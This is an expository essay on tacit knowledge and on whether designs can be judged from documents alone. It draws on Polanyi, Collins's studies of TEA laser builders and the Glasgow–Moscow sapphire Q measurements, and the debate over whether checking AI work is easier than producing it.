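# Tacit knowledge and why some designs can only be judged by building them

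## What tacit knowledge is and what judging a design on paper involves

Tacit knowledge is knowledge or skill that nobody has fully put into words, diagrams, equations or programs, and that perhaps nobody could. People can record explicit knowledge in these forms and so pass it on to someone they never meet. The difference matters when people must decide whether a design will work before anyone has built it. Engineers, regulators and weapons laboratories make such decisions, and increasingly so do people who receive designs from AI systems. They rely largely on documents, which contain only the explicit part of what the makers know.

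### Polanyi's idea

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who emigrated to Britain and turned to philosophy. His *Personal Knowledge* (1958) attacked the picture of the scientist as a detached follower of rules. Eight years later, *The Tacit Dimension* summarized his own view as "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi had a political stake in this view. Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Polanyi was fighting proposals for the state to plan scientific research, and no ministry could take over knowledge held only by practising scientists.

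Polanyi (1962) used the bicycle as his everyday example in *Tacit Knowing*. He wrote that a rider can keep her balance for years with no idea, or a completely wrong idea, of how she does it. She attends to the ride and relies on many small muscular acts, which she knows only through their result. If she turned her attention to the acts themselves, she would wobble. Polanyi granted that a motion study could identify some of these acts, but he replied that the rider knew how to ride before the study, and that a pupil who has learned every act still has to find the knack of combining them. He also accepted that cycling can be taught, but argued that the instructions work only because the pupil discovers for herself something the teacher did not manage to say.

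Later writers on weapons and technology tend to borrow their definitions from a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* written with Graham Spinardi. It defines explicit knowledge as whatever people can formulate in words or symbols, and therefore store and copy, and tacit knowledge as what they have not formulated completely "and perhaps cannot". The second definition includes knowledge that people could write down but haven't. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) describes Iranian engineers who had ample information on building centrifuges and still saw many of them go out of balance and disintegrate. The technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, and a trace of sweat is enough to wreck a rotor turning 60,000 times a minute or more. Carrigan counts what they lacked as tacit knowledge, although the instruction "wear gloves during assembly" would have conveyed it.

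Knowledge that cannot be written down at all is harder to define. Thornton (2020), in *Tacit knowledge*, discusses another of Polanyi's examples, the surgeon who knows how the organs are packed together in the body. Polanyi held that a thousand thin cross-sections would fix the position of every organ, but that someone who knew all thousand might still not know the arrangement. Thornton finds this odd, because if the cross-sections and a note of how they fit together determine where everything lies, they seem to state what the surgeon knows. This is a fair objection to calling the knowledge unsayable, but it is little help to someone reading engineering drawings, because the drawings may show where every part goes and she still has to assemble the machine in her head.

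Polanyi's examples of tacit knowledge include recognition as well as practical skills such as cycling, and recognition is closer to what a reviewer does. He noted that lists of symptoms are useless to medical students until they have learned to apply them at the bedside. He also told a story about Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union. Fuchs hesitated when he was shown photographs of his suspected accomplice, and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking about.

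Thornton's account of chick-sexing, the job of telling male from female chicks a day after hatching, gives some idea of how people acquire this kind of judgement. After four to six weeks of instruction and practice, a beginner could sort 200 chicks in 25 minutes with 95% accuracy. After years of practice, people could sort more than 1,000 an hour with 98% accuracy. Learners often started from diagrams and later stopped needing them, so the skill was less mysterious than some writers have made it sound. Chick-sexers also learn to judge without making anything, so the fact that a judgement is tacit does not by itself show that only a maker can have it.

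### What a reviewer has to go on

In a paper review, reviewers judge a design from its written description, drawings and calculations before it is built. The drawings give shapes, materials and tolerances, which are how far each dimension may vary. The calculations show that the parts should bear their loads if the assumptions about those loads are right. Often there is also a simulation, a longer calculation done by a program, which can be no more accurate than the physics and measurements it uses. The designer also gives reasons for the choices made, such as why the design uses a particular alloy or why a simpler layout would not work.

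The reviewer has to infer much that these documents don't state, such as whether an ordinary workshop can hold the tolerances, whether the loads in service will match those in the calculation, and what the fitters will do where the drawing gives no instructions. She must also judge whether the list of dangers is complete, and the documents won't show a danger that nobody thought of.

Reviewers judge a design partly by who produced it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on handing research over to AI systems, Carlsmith distinguishes evaluation that focuses on an output from evaluation that focuses on the process behind it, and observes that most real evaluation mixes the two. Reviewers more readily accept a bridge design from an engineer who has already built twenty sound bridges. This is reasonable because her record is evidence of knowledge that the drawings do not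 contain, and it may be the only such evidence the reviewer has.

### Why a competent reviewer misses a flaw

A careful and honest reviewer can still approve a bad design for three reasons. It helps to separate them because people tend to blame all three on a lack of experience.

Sometimes a reviewer lacks relevant knowledge that other people have. Suppose the drawing for a pump specifies a common grease on a rubber seal. Every fitter in the yard knows from replacing seals that this grease makes this rubber swell within a month, but no manual mentions it. The reviewer has never fitted a seal, so she doesn't know to ask a fitter about the grease. She checks the pressures, finds them correct and approves the pump.

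Sometimes the people who have the knowledge cannot state it, or do not know that they have it. A glassblower writes down how she draws out a tube, including the temperature and the speed. She also slows her hand as the wall thins, but she leaves this out because she does not know she does it. An engineer designs a machine that follows her procedure exactly, and a reviewer confirms that the design matches it. When the machine is built, its tubes crack. Asking the glassblower would not have revealed the omission, because she would have described the same procedure.

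Sometimes nobody has the knowledge, written or tacit, until the design is built. For example, a valve might join two new alloys that no one has used together, and the joint might turn brittle after a few hundred hours in hot water.

The pump and the glass tube are cases of tacit knowledge. The valve is not, because there was nothing yet for anyone to know, even tacitly. The distinction can blur, since an old welder may distrust every joint between unlike metals and happen to be right about this one, but it is worth keeping. The bicycle is a real example of a design whose behaviour nobody yet knew. In *The stability of the bicycle* (2006, reprinted from the *Physics Today* archives), Jones tried to learn what keeps a bicycle up by building ones that lacked some supposedly stabilising feature. On one he mounted a second front wheel, clear of the ground, and spun it backwards to cancel the gyroscopic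 effect of the first. He meant it to be unridable, but he rode it easily. Millions of people already had the skill of cycling, but Jones learned this only by building the bicycle and riding it.

The remedies differ accordingly. A wider panel might have caught the problem with the grease. For the glass tube, someone would have had to watch the glassblower at work, or show the drawings to an experienced glassblower and take her unease seriously. For the valve, someone had to make the joint and heat it. But all three designs would look the same to the reviewer, because none of the documents had anything wrong in them.

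### Building from documents and judging from them

People often use the term "tacit knowledge" to cover two claims. The first is that people cannot build a certain thing from documents alone. The second is that they cannot judge from documents alone whether it would work. The classic studies tested the first claim by looking at whether people could get a device to work. Harry Collins, a sociologist, studied which laboratories managed to copy a new laser and from whom they had learned. MacKenzie and Spinardi studied how nuclear weapons programmes fared with published physics and borrowed plans. Neither study measured how many faulty designs reviewers could catch in a mix of sound and faulty ones.

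Being able to judge a design on paper doesn't imply being able to make it, or vice versa. Many people can read a recipe and see that it has far too much salt, even though they couldn't cook the dish. A careful amateur can build a shed from a plan without knowing whether the roof will survive a heavy snowfall.

It is unclear whether building a design or judging it on paper takes more tacit knowledge. Judging might take less, because a reviewer can reject a design for one fatal fault, while a builder has to get everything right. But a builder can learn from failed attempts. If a tube cracks, she tries again more slowly, and by the tenth tube she has learned something that was never in the instructions. A reviewer who approves a drawing finds out whether it worked only when it is too late to help, if at all. Findings about building are therefore only indirect evidence about judging. They show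 that the documents leave something out, but not whether a reviewer needs to know it.

### The assumption that checking is easier than making

People who delegate difficult work usually count on it being easier to check than to do. The AI researcher Wei gives two standard examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Leike claims in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that the same holds for academic research, including research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. If so, an overseer (the person or group who decides whether to accept a design) can judge work that they could not have produced.

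But the layperson checks the website by opening it and clicking on things, whereas someone reviewing a design on paper has no finished product to use. Wei himself says that for some data-processing programs, checking that someone else's code works takes as long as writing it afresh. Other proposals take far longer to check than to make. Anyone can suggest a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

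The assumption is related to a formal question in computer science, whether P equals NP. Roughly, NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class it can solve quickly. The question was still open in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026), though most specialists believe that the two classes differ and that some solutions are therefore far easier to check than to find. The online post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* points out that this would not make checking easier in general, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than finding. For example, it is trivial to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell, for every program, whether it stops.

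A critic replying beneath the post disagreed, giving the example of someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is so close to six inches that it's hard to measure, they can ask for a taller one. The critic argued that a checker doesn't need to settle every borderline case, because she can send back anything that isn't clearly good. The critic added that reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing one, and that catching fraud takes far less effort than committing it. The reply was that reviewers look efficient because nobody expects them to catch everything.

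The number of acceptable solutions also affects how hard a design is to make compared with how hard it is to judge. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) shows that making gets easier as the share of correct answers grows, since the maker needs only one of them, while the checker must assess any answer given. For example, thousands of different bridges would stand up over a given river, and the designer can choose one she understands thoroughly, but the reviewer has to judge whichever one she submits.

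Mathematics offers some direct evidence for the assumption. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three AI models wrote solutions to hard problems and then marked their own steps, with human annotators' judgments as the standard. On nearly all the problems, the share of steps a model judged accurately was higher than the share it had written correctly. A model that approved every step would have scored exactly the share it had written correctly, so the result shows that the models did better than they would have by approving everything. In mathematics, though, explicit rules determine whether a step is right, and almost everything needed to judge it is on the page.

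When knowledge is tacit, the advice to send back anything doubtful can fail, because it works only for a reviewer who feels the doubt, and the reviewer of the pump felt none. The critic's best argument has a similar problem. He argued that it may be very hard to tell whether a program has a security hole but quite easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one, so an overseer can rely on helpers who point out faults. This is often true of software, since the helper can demonstrate the attack. But if the glassblower looks at the drawings of the machine and says only that it seems wrong to her, she may be right, and the reviewer can't confirm it without making a tube.

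A related problem remains open in formal work on overseeing AI systems. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) sets out methods for a weak checker to verify the work of a much stronger AI system, provided the checker has a description of the computation to be done. It leaves for future work the case where no such description exists because people do not know how to do the task themselves. A reviewer who depends on the glassblower's eye is a little better off, since the glassblower can apply the standard, but she cannot write it down for anyone else to check against.

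## What laser builders and sapphire experimenters could not learn from papers

Harry Collins began studying the TEA laser in 1971, as a master's student at the University of Essex. Fetz and Collins (2018) discuss how the study began in the interview *Cracking the Crystal in STS*. American researchers had traced how information spread among doctors, and Collins meant to do something similar for a new kind of laser, but he expected the process to be more like learning a language than passing on messages. So he asked people what they had read and whom they had talked to, and also compared those whose laser worked with those whose didn't. He had never heard of tacit knowledge until a journal referee told him he was describing it, and he added the term before the paper came out.

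### The laser and the laboratories

A gas laser needs an electric current through the gas to supply the energy that comes out as light. In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power from such lasers by raising the gas pressure. But above a few thousandths of an atmosphere, the current usually stops spreading evenly and jumps across in an arc, like a small lightning bolt. The TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric pressure") laser avoids this by using pulses of current too short for an arc to build up, and by sending them across the gas instead of along the beam, which keeps the voltage manageable.

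In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) gave the laboratories false names and called the one that invented the laser "Origin". Origin was a Canadian defence laboratory. It had a version working early in 1968 and a more sophisticated one by that autumn, but kept both secret for two years. When Origin announced the laser early in 1970, nobody else had got a gas laser to work at pressures above about half an atmosphere.

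The early design was the "pin-bar" laser, named after its electrodes. Anyone who had built one before could build another in a few days. The later "double discharge" laser, in which a preliminary discharge ionises the gas and triggers the main pulse, could take several weeks because some of its parts were hard to machine. Equipment for either laser cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would have, so lack of money probably doesn't explain the failures that followed.

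In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, by asking at each one who else was doing so and following up the names. To check for any he had missed, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through grant applications to the Science Research Council and looked for articles that cited the original papers. He found three laboratories through the questionnaire, four through the grant applications and one through the citations, all of which he already knew about. Five of the seven were university departments and two were government laboratories, including a defence laboratory he called Grimbledon. He interviewed people at each, usually with much technical discussion and a tour of the laboratory, and later did the same at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

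Collins could easily tell who had learned to build the laser, because a working one gives out a powerful infrared beam. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) he said that the beam would make the laboratory wall smoke. Few experiments offer so plain a test. When he went on to study detectors of gravitational waves, the physicists were still arguing about whether a good detector ought to detect anything, so neither he nor they could say which ones worked. (Collins later called this circle the experimenters' regress.)

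### How far the literature got people

None of the people Collins spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Every laboratory with a working laser, except Origin, had learned from another that already had one, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff. In four of the twelve links Collins mapped, somebody had gone to work at another laboratory for a while. Even after a visit, people often built a laser that failed and had to telephone or go back.

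The articles mainly kept people informed about who had done what, and they were not very good even for that. Most British scientists first heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist* about a "plywood laser" (one version had a plywood box around the gas), months before the first article appeared in a scientific journal.

Some of the failures show only that people could not build a laser from articles that left things out on purpose, not that nobody could have written down what was missing. Collins has given different accounts of how good the articles were. He told Physics Today that the journals had contained very good information about how to build the laser. But in 1974 he wrote that scientists had published at least the early articles as "priority claims and little else", and some of the people he interviewed thought that these would have misled a builder more than they helped.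 A member of Origin told him that an article always contained enough to show that its authors had done something, and never enough for anyone else to do it.

A fairer test was beginning as Collins wrote. A new article in the *Review of Scientific Instruments* gave scale drawings, coordinates, photographs, instructions for making a special cutting tool and the manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory set out to build a laser from it, and first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. After the call, the laboratory decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium and to pay someone else to machine them. Collins did not yet know the outcome.

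Collins also accepted that someone might reinvent the laser without any contact. Grimbledon and a French laboratory had built double discharge lasers no more than six months after Origin did. Laboratories also chose whether to arrange visits, so those that did may already have been more determined or better connected. These influences are hard to separate with only a dozen or so laboratories. The case for tacit knowledge is stronger where he could identify what a particular builder had been missing.

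### What the builders were missing

Laser builders who relied on papers did not know, for example, how long one wire should be. A TEA laser has a large capacitor, which stores electric charge and releases it in a pulse. A circuit diagram shows that a lead connects the capacitor to the top electrode, but it does not show the lead's length. The capacitor is big and heavy, so someone working from the diagram naturally puts it on the bench, as Collins explained to Physics Today, which makes the lead too long. A long lead has a high inductance, so it resists rapid changes in current, and this laser depends on rapid pulses. People who had visited a laboratory with a working laser had seen a complicated metal framework that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and they built one too.

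A builder could know that the leads had to be short without knowing how short. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, reprints his account of working with the physicist Bob Harrison on Harrison's first TEA laser. Harrison knew the requirement and made the leads what he considered short, but the laser did not work. He eventually found that he had to mount the capacitors upside down in a strong steel frame, with their terminals very near the electrode, to get the leads short enough. Later, when people understood the inductance better, they settled on a limit of eight inches. Before then, a reviewer could only have checked a drawing for "short" leads, and would have passed Harrison's first design.

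People made the opposite mistake with the electrodes. In one version of the double discharge laser, the electrodes had a curved shape called a Rogowski profile. The laboratory that developed it gave others the equations for the curve and the impression that they must machine it very precisely. One British laboratory found this impossible. Another had made the shape roughly, with templates and a file, and an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. Collins reckoned that the stuck laboratory could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours. A careful reviewer working from the equations would probably have approved the long lead and rejected the banister rail.

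People with working lasers did not always know why the lasers worked. One developer had four mutually contradictory theories of how the double discharge laser operated. A spokesman at Origin told Collins about another laboratory whose laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, a component nobody then thought important. He said he had seen this only because of his previous experience. The laser's builders could not have told a visitor to copy the transformer because they did not know it mattered.

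This may be what happened to a British group that built a seemingly exact copy of a successful laser. It didn't work, they couldn't find out why, and they gave up. But the copy may have been fine and the group unlucky. Another scientist told Collins that laboratories avoided demonstrating their big lasers because the lasers worked perhaps one day in five, and nobody could predict which day.

The chemist Jay Labinger (1995), writing in *Science as Culture*, thought that Collins had missed much of the point of such efforts. He argued that no two experiments are ever identical, so a major reason for repeating one is to find out which features are essential. He thought the scientist who built a laser alongside Collins was trying to do this, and complained that Collins had presented replication mainly as a way to demonstrate competence or pursue a personal agenda. The banister rail example supports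 Labinger's view, because nobody had good evidence about how accurate the electrodes needed to be until a laboratory used the rail. That laboratory learned something about the design that its inventors may not have known.

Scientists also kept things back. Nobody told Collins that they had been refused a visit, and nearly everyone said at first that their laboratory was open to all, but some hosts showed only part of the apparatus. Others answered every question and volunteered nothing, which worked because the visitors did not know what to ask. One man said that he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Many scientists were afraid that a larger laboratory would use their ideas to get ahead. Grimbledon was so far ahead that it had little to fear, and it became the main source of help for the rest of Britain. A designer who answered a reviewer's questions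 and volunteered nothing would keep things back in the same way, and she would think that he had been open with her.

### Experts who judged the laser without building it

Most of the study concerns building, but it also contains a few examples of people judging. Before the first TEA laser existed, people assured the inventors, sometimes in writing, that the principle could not possibly work. The inventors went ahead by trial and error. The doubts were presumably reasonable, since a current through gas at such pressures usually turns into an arc. In late 1969, when the laser had been working for well over a year, a journal rejected Origin's first article because the referee did not find it particularly interesting.

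The experts who gave these assurances judged a design on paper and got it wrong. How much weight their error deserves is hard to judge, because people remember the warnings that an inventor proved wrong, and nobody kept a list of the other high-pressure lasers that experts dismissed. Most of those may have deserved it. The referee made a different kind of mistake. He misjudged the laser's importance, which he could have done even if he believed every word of the article.

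The inventors themselves were not especially good at predicting the laser's behaviour. When they developed the double discharge version, they first replaced the pins with rows of fins, which did not work well. They guessed that the electric field was too even, and added a row of trigger wires to disturb it. The discharge improved, but for a different reason than they had expected. If they had submitted the design to a reviewer with their explanation, she might well have rejected a good design because the explanation was wrong.

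### People who had the particulars but had not built one

Every laboratory that passed on the skill had a working TEA laser of its own. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had "all the particulars" but had not built the laser, and both failed. One of the main findings of his 1985 book, *Changing Order*, was that no scientist had succeeded in building the laser with the help of a middleman who had not built one. He also found that people could not tell whether they had acquired the skill until they tried to use it.

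Much like a reviewer, a middleman has the documents and may have talked to the people who wrote them, but has never had to make the device work. Nobody tested the middlemen in Collins's study as judges, though, and they might have been quite good at noticing that a lead was too long even though they never thought to mention leads. The two failures in the 1974 paper are also little evidence, especially since people who learned from successful builders often failed too. But if people cannot tell whether they have a skill, reviewers have a worse problem than builders, who find out when their laser doesn't work.

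### The Q of sapphire

The laser builders knew that a TEA laser was possible, but for about twenty years physicists outside Moscow could not be sure whether certain Russian measurements of sapphire crystals were correct.

The Russians measured the quality factor, or Q, which describes how slowly a vibrating object loses energy. It equals 2π times the energy stored in the vibration, divided by the energy lost in one cycle. A bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. The vibration's amplitude halves after about 0.22 × Q cycles, so experimenters can find Q by setting a crystal ringing and measuring how quickly the ringing fades.

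Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, writes that until the summer of 1999 nobody outside that university had measured more than about 50 million. The crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so a Q of 400 million means that the vibration takes about 37 minutes to fall by half, and a Q of 50 million means that it takes less than five. (Collins's article says that it can take tens of years, apparently because he read Q as a number of seconds. He also says that a good crystal needs about 20 minutes of measurement, which fits the shorter time.)

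The question had become urgent because physicists wanted sapphire mirrors for the next generation of gravitational-wave detectors. Every mirror vibrates slightly by itself. If its Q is high, the vibration stays within a narrow band of frequencies and is less likely to hide the signal. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth in Australia tried to repeat the Russian result.

From the publications alone, Western physicists had reasons both to believe and to doubt the high Q that the Russians reported for sapphire. Such a value broke no law of physics. Errors in this experiment also tend to make the result too low, since a crystal can lose energy to its surroundings in many unnoticed ways and has hardly any way of gaining it. But it would have been very easy to cheat, for example by putting a false time scale on the chart. The Russians might also have had unusual crystals, as their early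 work on sapphire was for the guidance systems of cruise missiles, and they did nothing to clear this up. Few Western physicists knew Russian laboratories well enough to say which were reliable. They knew of Braginsky, but he had once publicly disagreed with the American physicist Robert Dicke about an earlier experiment, and not everyone thought he had won the argument.

In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Soon afterwards one of the Russians, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 different ways of suspending it, but the Q never rose above about 20 million. When they wrote to tell him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that the piece was not as good as he had said. He returned in the summer of 1999 with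 another piece. After spending 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, the group measured a Q of more than 100 million in mid-June, the first such result in the West. They got a similar figure from a crystal grown in America. A member of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

### Thread, clamps and pork fat

The method is easy to describe. The experimenters hang a sapphire cylinder, five to ten centimetres long, in a loop of thread or wire around its middle, and clamp the two ends of the loop above it. They put the assembly in a chamber and pump out the air. Then they set the crystal ringing with an electric field, switch the field off, and use a laser to track the fading movement of one end.

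The crystal can lose energy through almost everything that touches it. If the thread's natural frequency matches the crystal's, the thread draws off energy. The thread can also lose energy by rubbing against the crystal or the clamp, so the clamp must grip it sharply at the point where it enters, but not so sharply that it cuts through. Any of these losses gives a low Q that looks exactly like the result for a poor crystal.

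Collins describes what the Glasgow group learned from watching Checkhov. They had hung the crystals on steel piano wire about as long as a real detector would need. He used fine Chinese silk and kept it as short as possible, because the natural frequencies of a short thread are further apart and so less likely to coincide with the crystal's. They had pumped out the chamber for two and a half hours before every measurement. He pumped for half as long and accepted a worse vacuum until the final run, which gave him time for more attempts. When several runs in a morning gave the same Q, the Glasgow group had tended to conclude that this was the Q of the crystal. Checkhov needed the extra attempts because he would go on making tiny changes for days before he believed such a result.

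A little fat between the thread and the crystal reduces friction, but too much lets the crystal wobble and too little makes the thread stick and slip. The Glasgow group had been using a commercial vacuum grease and changed to lard. Checkhov had two ways of greasing the thread. In one, he rubbed lard into a thicker thread, hung the crystal in it so that it left a thin track of fat, and then replaced it with the fine silk. In the other, he ran the silk across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Some people's skin worked better for this than others', and the experimenters began to record in the laboratory notebook whose grease was on the thread.

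Two of these points were already in print. In a book published in English in 1985, Braginsky and two colleagues mention that a fatty film between the thread and the crystal is important, and give pork fat as an example. The book also has a diagram of a crystal on a very short thread. But readers could easily assume the diagram was not to scale, and they could not learn from the remark about fat how much to use or how badly things would go without it. A reviewer who knew the book by heart could still have approved an experiment with long steel wires, because she would not have known which remarks mattered most.

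An experienced person could judge the grease by eye. When a run that Collins watched gave a slightly lower Q than expected, one of the Glasgow physicists told him the band of fat on the crystal had looked a little thin. This sounds like the kind of recognition Polanyi had in mind, but it would have been better evidence if the physicist had predicted the low figure instead of explaining it afterward.

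### Five reasons why knowledge needs personal contact

Collins used the sapphire case to distinguish five kinds of knowledge that scientists pass on when they work together but not in writing.

Concealed knowledge is what people keep to themselves or what journals have no room for, such as the tricks the laser builders did not volunteer. Collins says this kind is not very interesting philosophically, but it matters a good deal to anyone who has to approve a design, because the designer often wants the approval and so has a reason to withhold information.

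Mismatched salience occurs when two sides think about different features of a difficult experiment, which has an indefinite number that might be important. Nobody is hiding anything. Checkhov did not realise that he needed to tell anyone to use a short thread, and the Glasgow group did not know to ask. The capacitor on the bench also seems to be a case of this, as does the pump whose reviewer never thought to ask a fitter about the grease.

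Ostensive knowledge is what people can convey by pointing, demonstrating or letting someone feel a thing, but not by words, diagrams or photographs. Examples are the right amount of lard and how much care to take over the clamp. The Russians had written that clamping was important, but there is no scale for "degree of care", and the Glasgow group understood how much was needed only when they saw Checkhov adjust the clamp again and again.

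A person has unrecognised knowledge when they do something without realising that it matters. A visitor may pick up the habit without either of them noticing, and then get the experiment to work after returning home. The glassblower who slows her hand as the wall of the tube thins has this kind of knowledge. The builders whose laser depended on an ordinary-looking transformer had it too, in a way.

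Collins calls the last kind "uncognized" or "uncognizable" knowledge. The standard example is the ability to speak one's native language correctly without knowing how. People acquire such knowledge by living among others who have it. Collins found none passing between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups had already learned to be physicists.

The same piece of knowledge can belong under several headings. Collins puts the greasing under mismatched salience, ostensive knowledge and unrecognised knowledge, so the list works better as a set of reasons why knowledge fails to pass between people than as a classification. In his 2010 book, he treats the knowledge under every heading except the last as something people could in principle have told each other, piece by piece.

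A reviewer can deal with mismatched salience and unrecognised knowledge the same way as with the pump and the glass tube, by asking more people or finding someone with an experienced eye, like the man at Origin. She may uncover concealed knowledge if she can make the designer worse off for withholding it. If the knowledge is ostensive, she has to look at the apparatus or an earlier version of it.

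### Trust that came before replication

After a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow physicists were convinced that the Russian result was right, about a year before they obtained it themselves. They had not seen the Russians measure a high Q. They remained convinced through three weeks of failure with Checkhov's crystal, and after he explained that he had left them the wrong one. Collins remarks that in research on the paranormal, the same events would come close to a disproof.

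He pressed the leader of the group to say why he was so sure. The answer was partly about character. After a week of working with someone, the man said, "you either trust them or you don't". But he also said that at the apparatus, Checkhov would propose a small change and the measurement would improve. Checkhov would warn them that some other change would make things worse, and when they tried it, it did. The group had seen him make a series of small, correct predictions, which was reasonable evidence that he understood the experiment, even though none of the predictions concerned a Q of 400 million. Someone who had read only the measurements from those months would have missed this evidence, and would have had good grounds for deciding that the Russians were wrong.

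This is an example of what Carlsmith calls evaluating the process behind a piece of work instead of the work itself. The group could not check the result, so they judged the man who produced it, and they judged correctly. But this is only one case, and it is well known because it ended in success. A careful and likeable experimenter who was mistaken might have inspired just as much trust, and the group would then have wasted another year. In this case, they were also reassured because it is hard to get a falsely high Q by accident.

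Trust also kept the sapphire experimenters going. Collins says that their trust led to the successful repetition, whereas people usually expect trust to come after it. A physicist similarly told him that the helium–neon laser took so much patience to start that nobody would have believed it could work unless they already knew that it did.

Personal contact may not have been the only way to repeat the Russian result. In July 1999, a month after the success in Glasgow, an Australian group briefly mentioned that it had done so independently, with a tungsten wire. Collins says only that the lack of tacit knowledge accounts for at least some of the twenty-year delay.

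### Reporting how hard a result was to get

Collins ended the sapphire study by proposing that scientists report in their papers how difficult a result had been to obtain, which he called a "second order measure of skill". The idea came from earlier work with Trevor Pinch and Larry Carbone on veterinary surgery. In his invented example, the experimenters state that their first success took 17 months and around 165 runs, each lasting about a day. They add that a new sample now takes them about seven runs of two hours each, with a range of one to 13 runs.

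Such a note tells people how long to keep trying before they decide that the thing is impossible, though it does not teach them the skill. Collins compares this to learning to ride a bicycle. Someone who believed that it took one minute to learn would fall off for a few minutes and conclude that nobody could ride one. In his example of such a note, the 17 months measure how hard it was to find the method, and the seven runs measure how hard it still is for people who have mastered it. The Glasgow group had most needed to know about the second difficulty, as they had not realised that even Checkhov had to try for days.

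The note would take up only a few lines of print. Collins admitted that it would look like a confession of weakness, since scientists now conventionally write as though their experiments had been easy. It would also help reviewers, because one who learned that a component had worked on three attempts out of 165 would ask very different questions from one who had read only that it worked. A design that nobody has built has no runs to count, so its designers could at best offer a record of how many attempts their earlier designs took and how far each one had changed between the first drawing and the version that worked.

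## Whether the missing knowledge can be written down or learned by machines

Some of what the first laser builders lacked, such as the eight-inch limit on the capacitor's leads, is now easy to write down, even though nobody could have told Harrison about it at the time. A reviewer can ask for better documents if the missing knowledge is merely unwritten, but if nobody can write it down, she has to find a person who has it.

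### How a difficult procedure becomes routine

In his sapphire article, Collins described four ways in which a procedure that once took rare skill becomes routine.

By talking and watching each other, people who work together learn tricks that someone concealed, details that nobody thought to mention, and things that someone has to show them. After Checkhov's visits, the Glasgow physicists could tell a newcomer to hang the crystal on a short silk thread.

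As science advances, people also find out what they had been doing without knowing it. The eight-inch limit came about this way. A slow-motion film might show the glassblower that she slows her hand, and she could then put that instruction in a letter.

A skill can spread through a whole community without anyone stating it, much as all the children in a town learn to speak the same language. It is then routine for everyone in the field, but an outsider still can't learn it from documents. It can also disappear with the people who practised it, which is why American weapons plants had to relearn how to make a material called Fogbank.

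Somebody can also build the skill into equipment that the user only has to switch on. Collins thought the sapphire measurement was heading this way. A recent example is AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments and run the instruments. Its users need little craft skill, but Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The system still depends on human expertise, though the person who requests the experiment doesn't supply it.

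Discussion and better science can add to a written manual, but spreading or packaging a skill does not. A procedure can therefore become completely routine while its written description stays as incomplete as before. A reviewer who knows that one factory performs an operation every day might wrongly conclude that the drawings are enough for another factory to do it.

### Relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge

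In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins reclassified tacit knowledge by what stops people from stating it. He called the three kinds relational (or weak), somatic (medium) and collective (strong).

Relational tacit knowledge goes unstated because of the relationships between people: who keeps secrets from whom, who has visited whose laboratory, what each assumes the other knows. The grease on the pump seal and the gloves in the Iranian centrifuge workshop are both examples. In principle, somebody could have told the right person any one of these things. But nobody can tell everything at once, and the speaker rarely knows what the listener lacks, so some relational knowledge will always remain untold, even among people who hide nothing. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, Collins called this category the key to distinguishing the three kinds of tacit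 knowledge. Without it, people tend to assume that knowledge nobody has stated cannot be put into words.

Somatic tacit knowledge is unstated because of how the human body and brain work. The usual example is Polanyi's bicycle, for which he gave a rule in *Personal Knowledge*. A rider who starts to tip to one side steers into a curve toward that side. To stay up while leaning at an angle θ and moving at speed v, she needs a curve of radius r = v²/(g tan θ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At twice the speed and the same lean, the curve needs to be only a quarter as sharp.

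The rule for balancing a bicycle fits on one line, but a learner can't measure her lean and work out the answer before she falls. Collins argued that this limit comes from human bodies and not from the knowledge itself. On a small asteroid, where gravity is so weak that a bicycle would take minutes to fall over, she could follow the rule as she might follow instructions for assembling a bookcase. Engineers have also built robots that ride bicycles. So again the knowledge can in principle be written down, though it is hard to learn the skill from what someone has written. A reviewer may be better off than a rider because she has time to do the calculation. This helps her only where somebody has found the rule, and nobody has yet found one for how a band of lard on a crystal ought to look.

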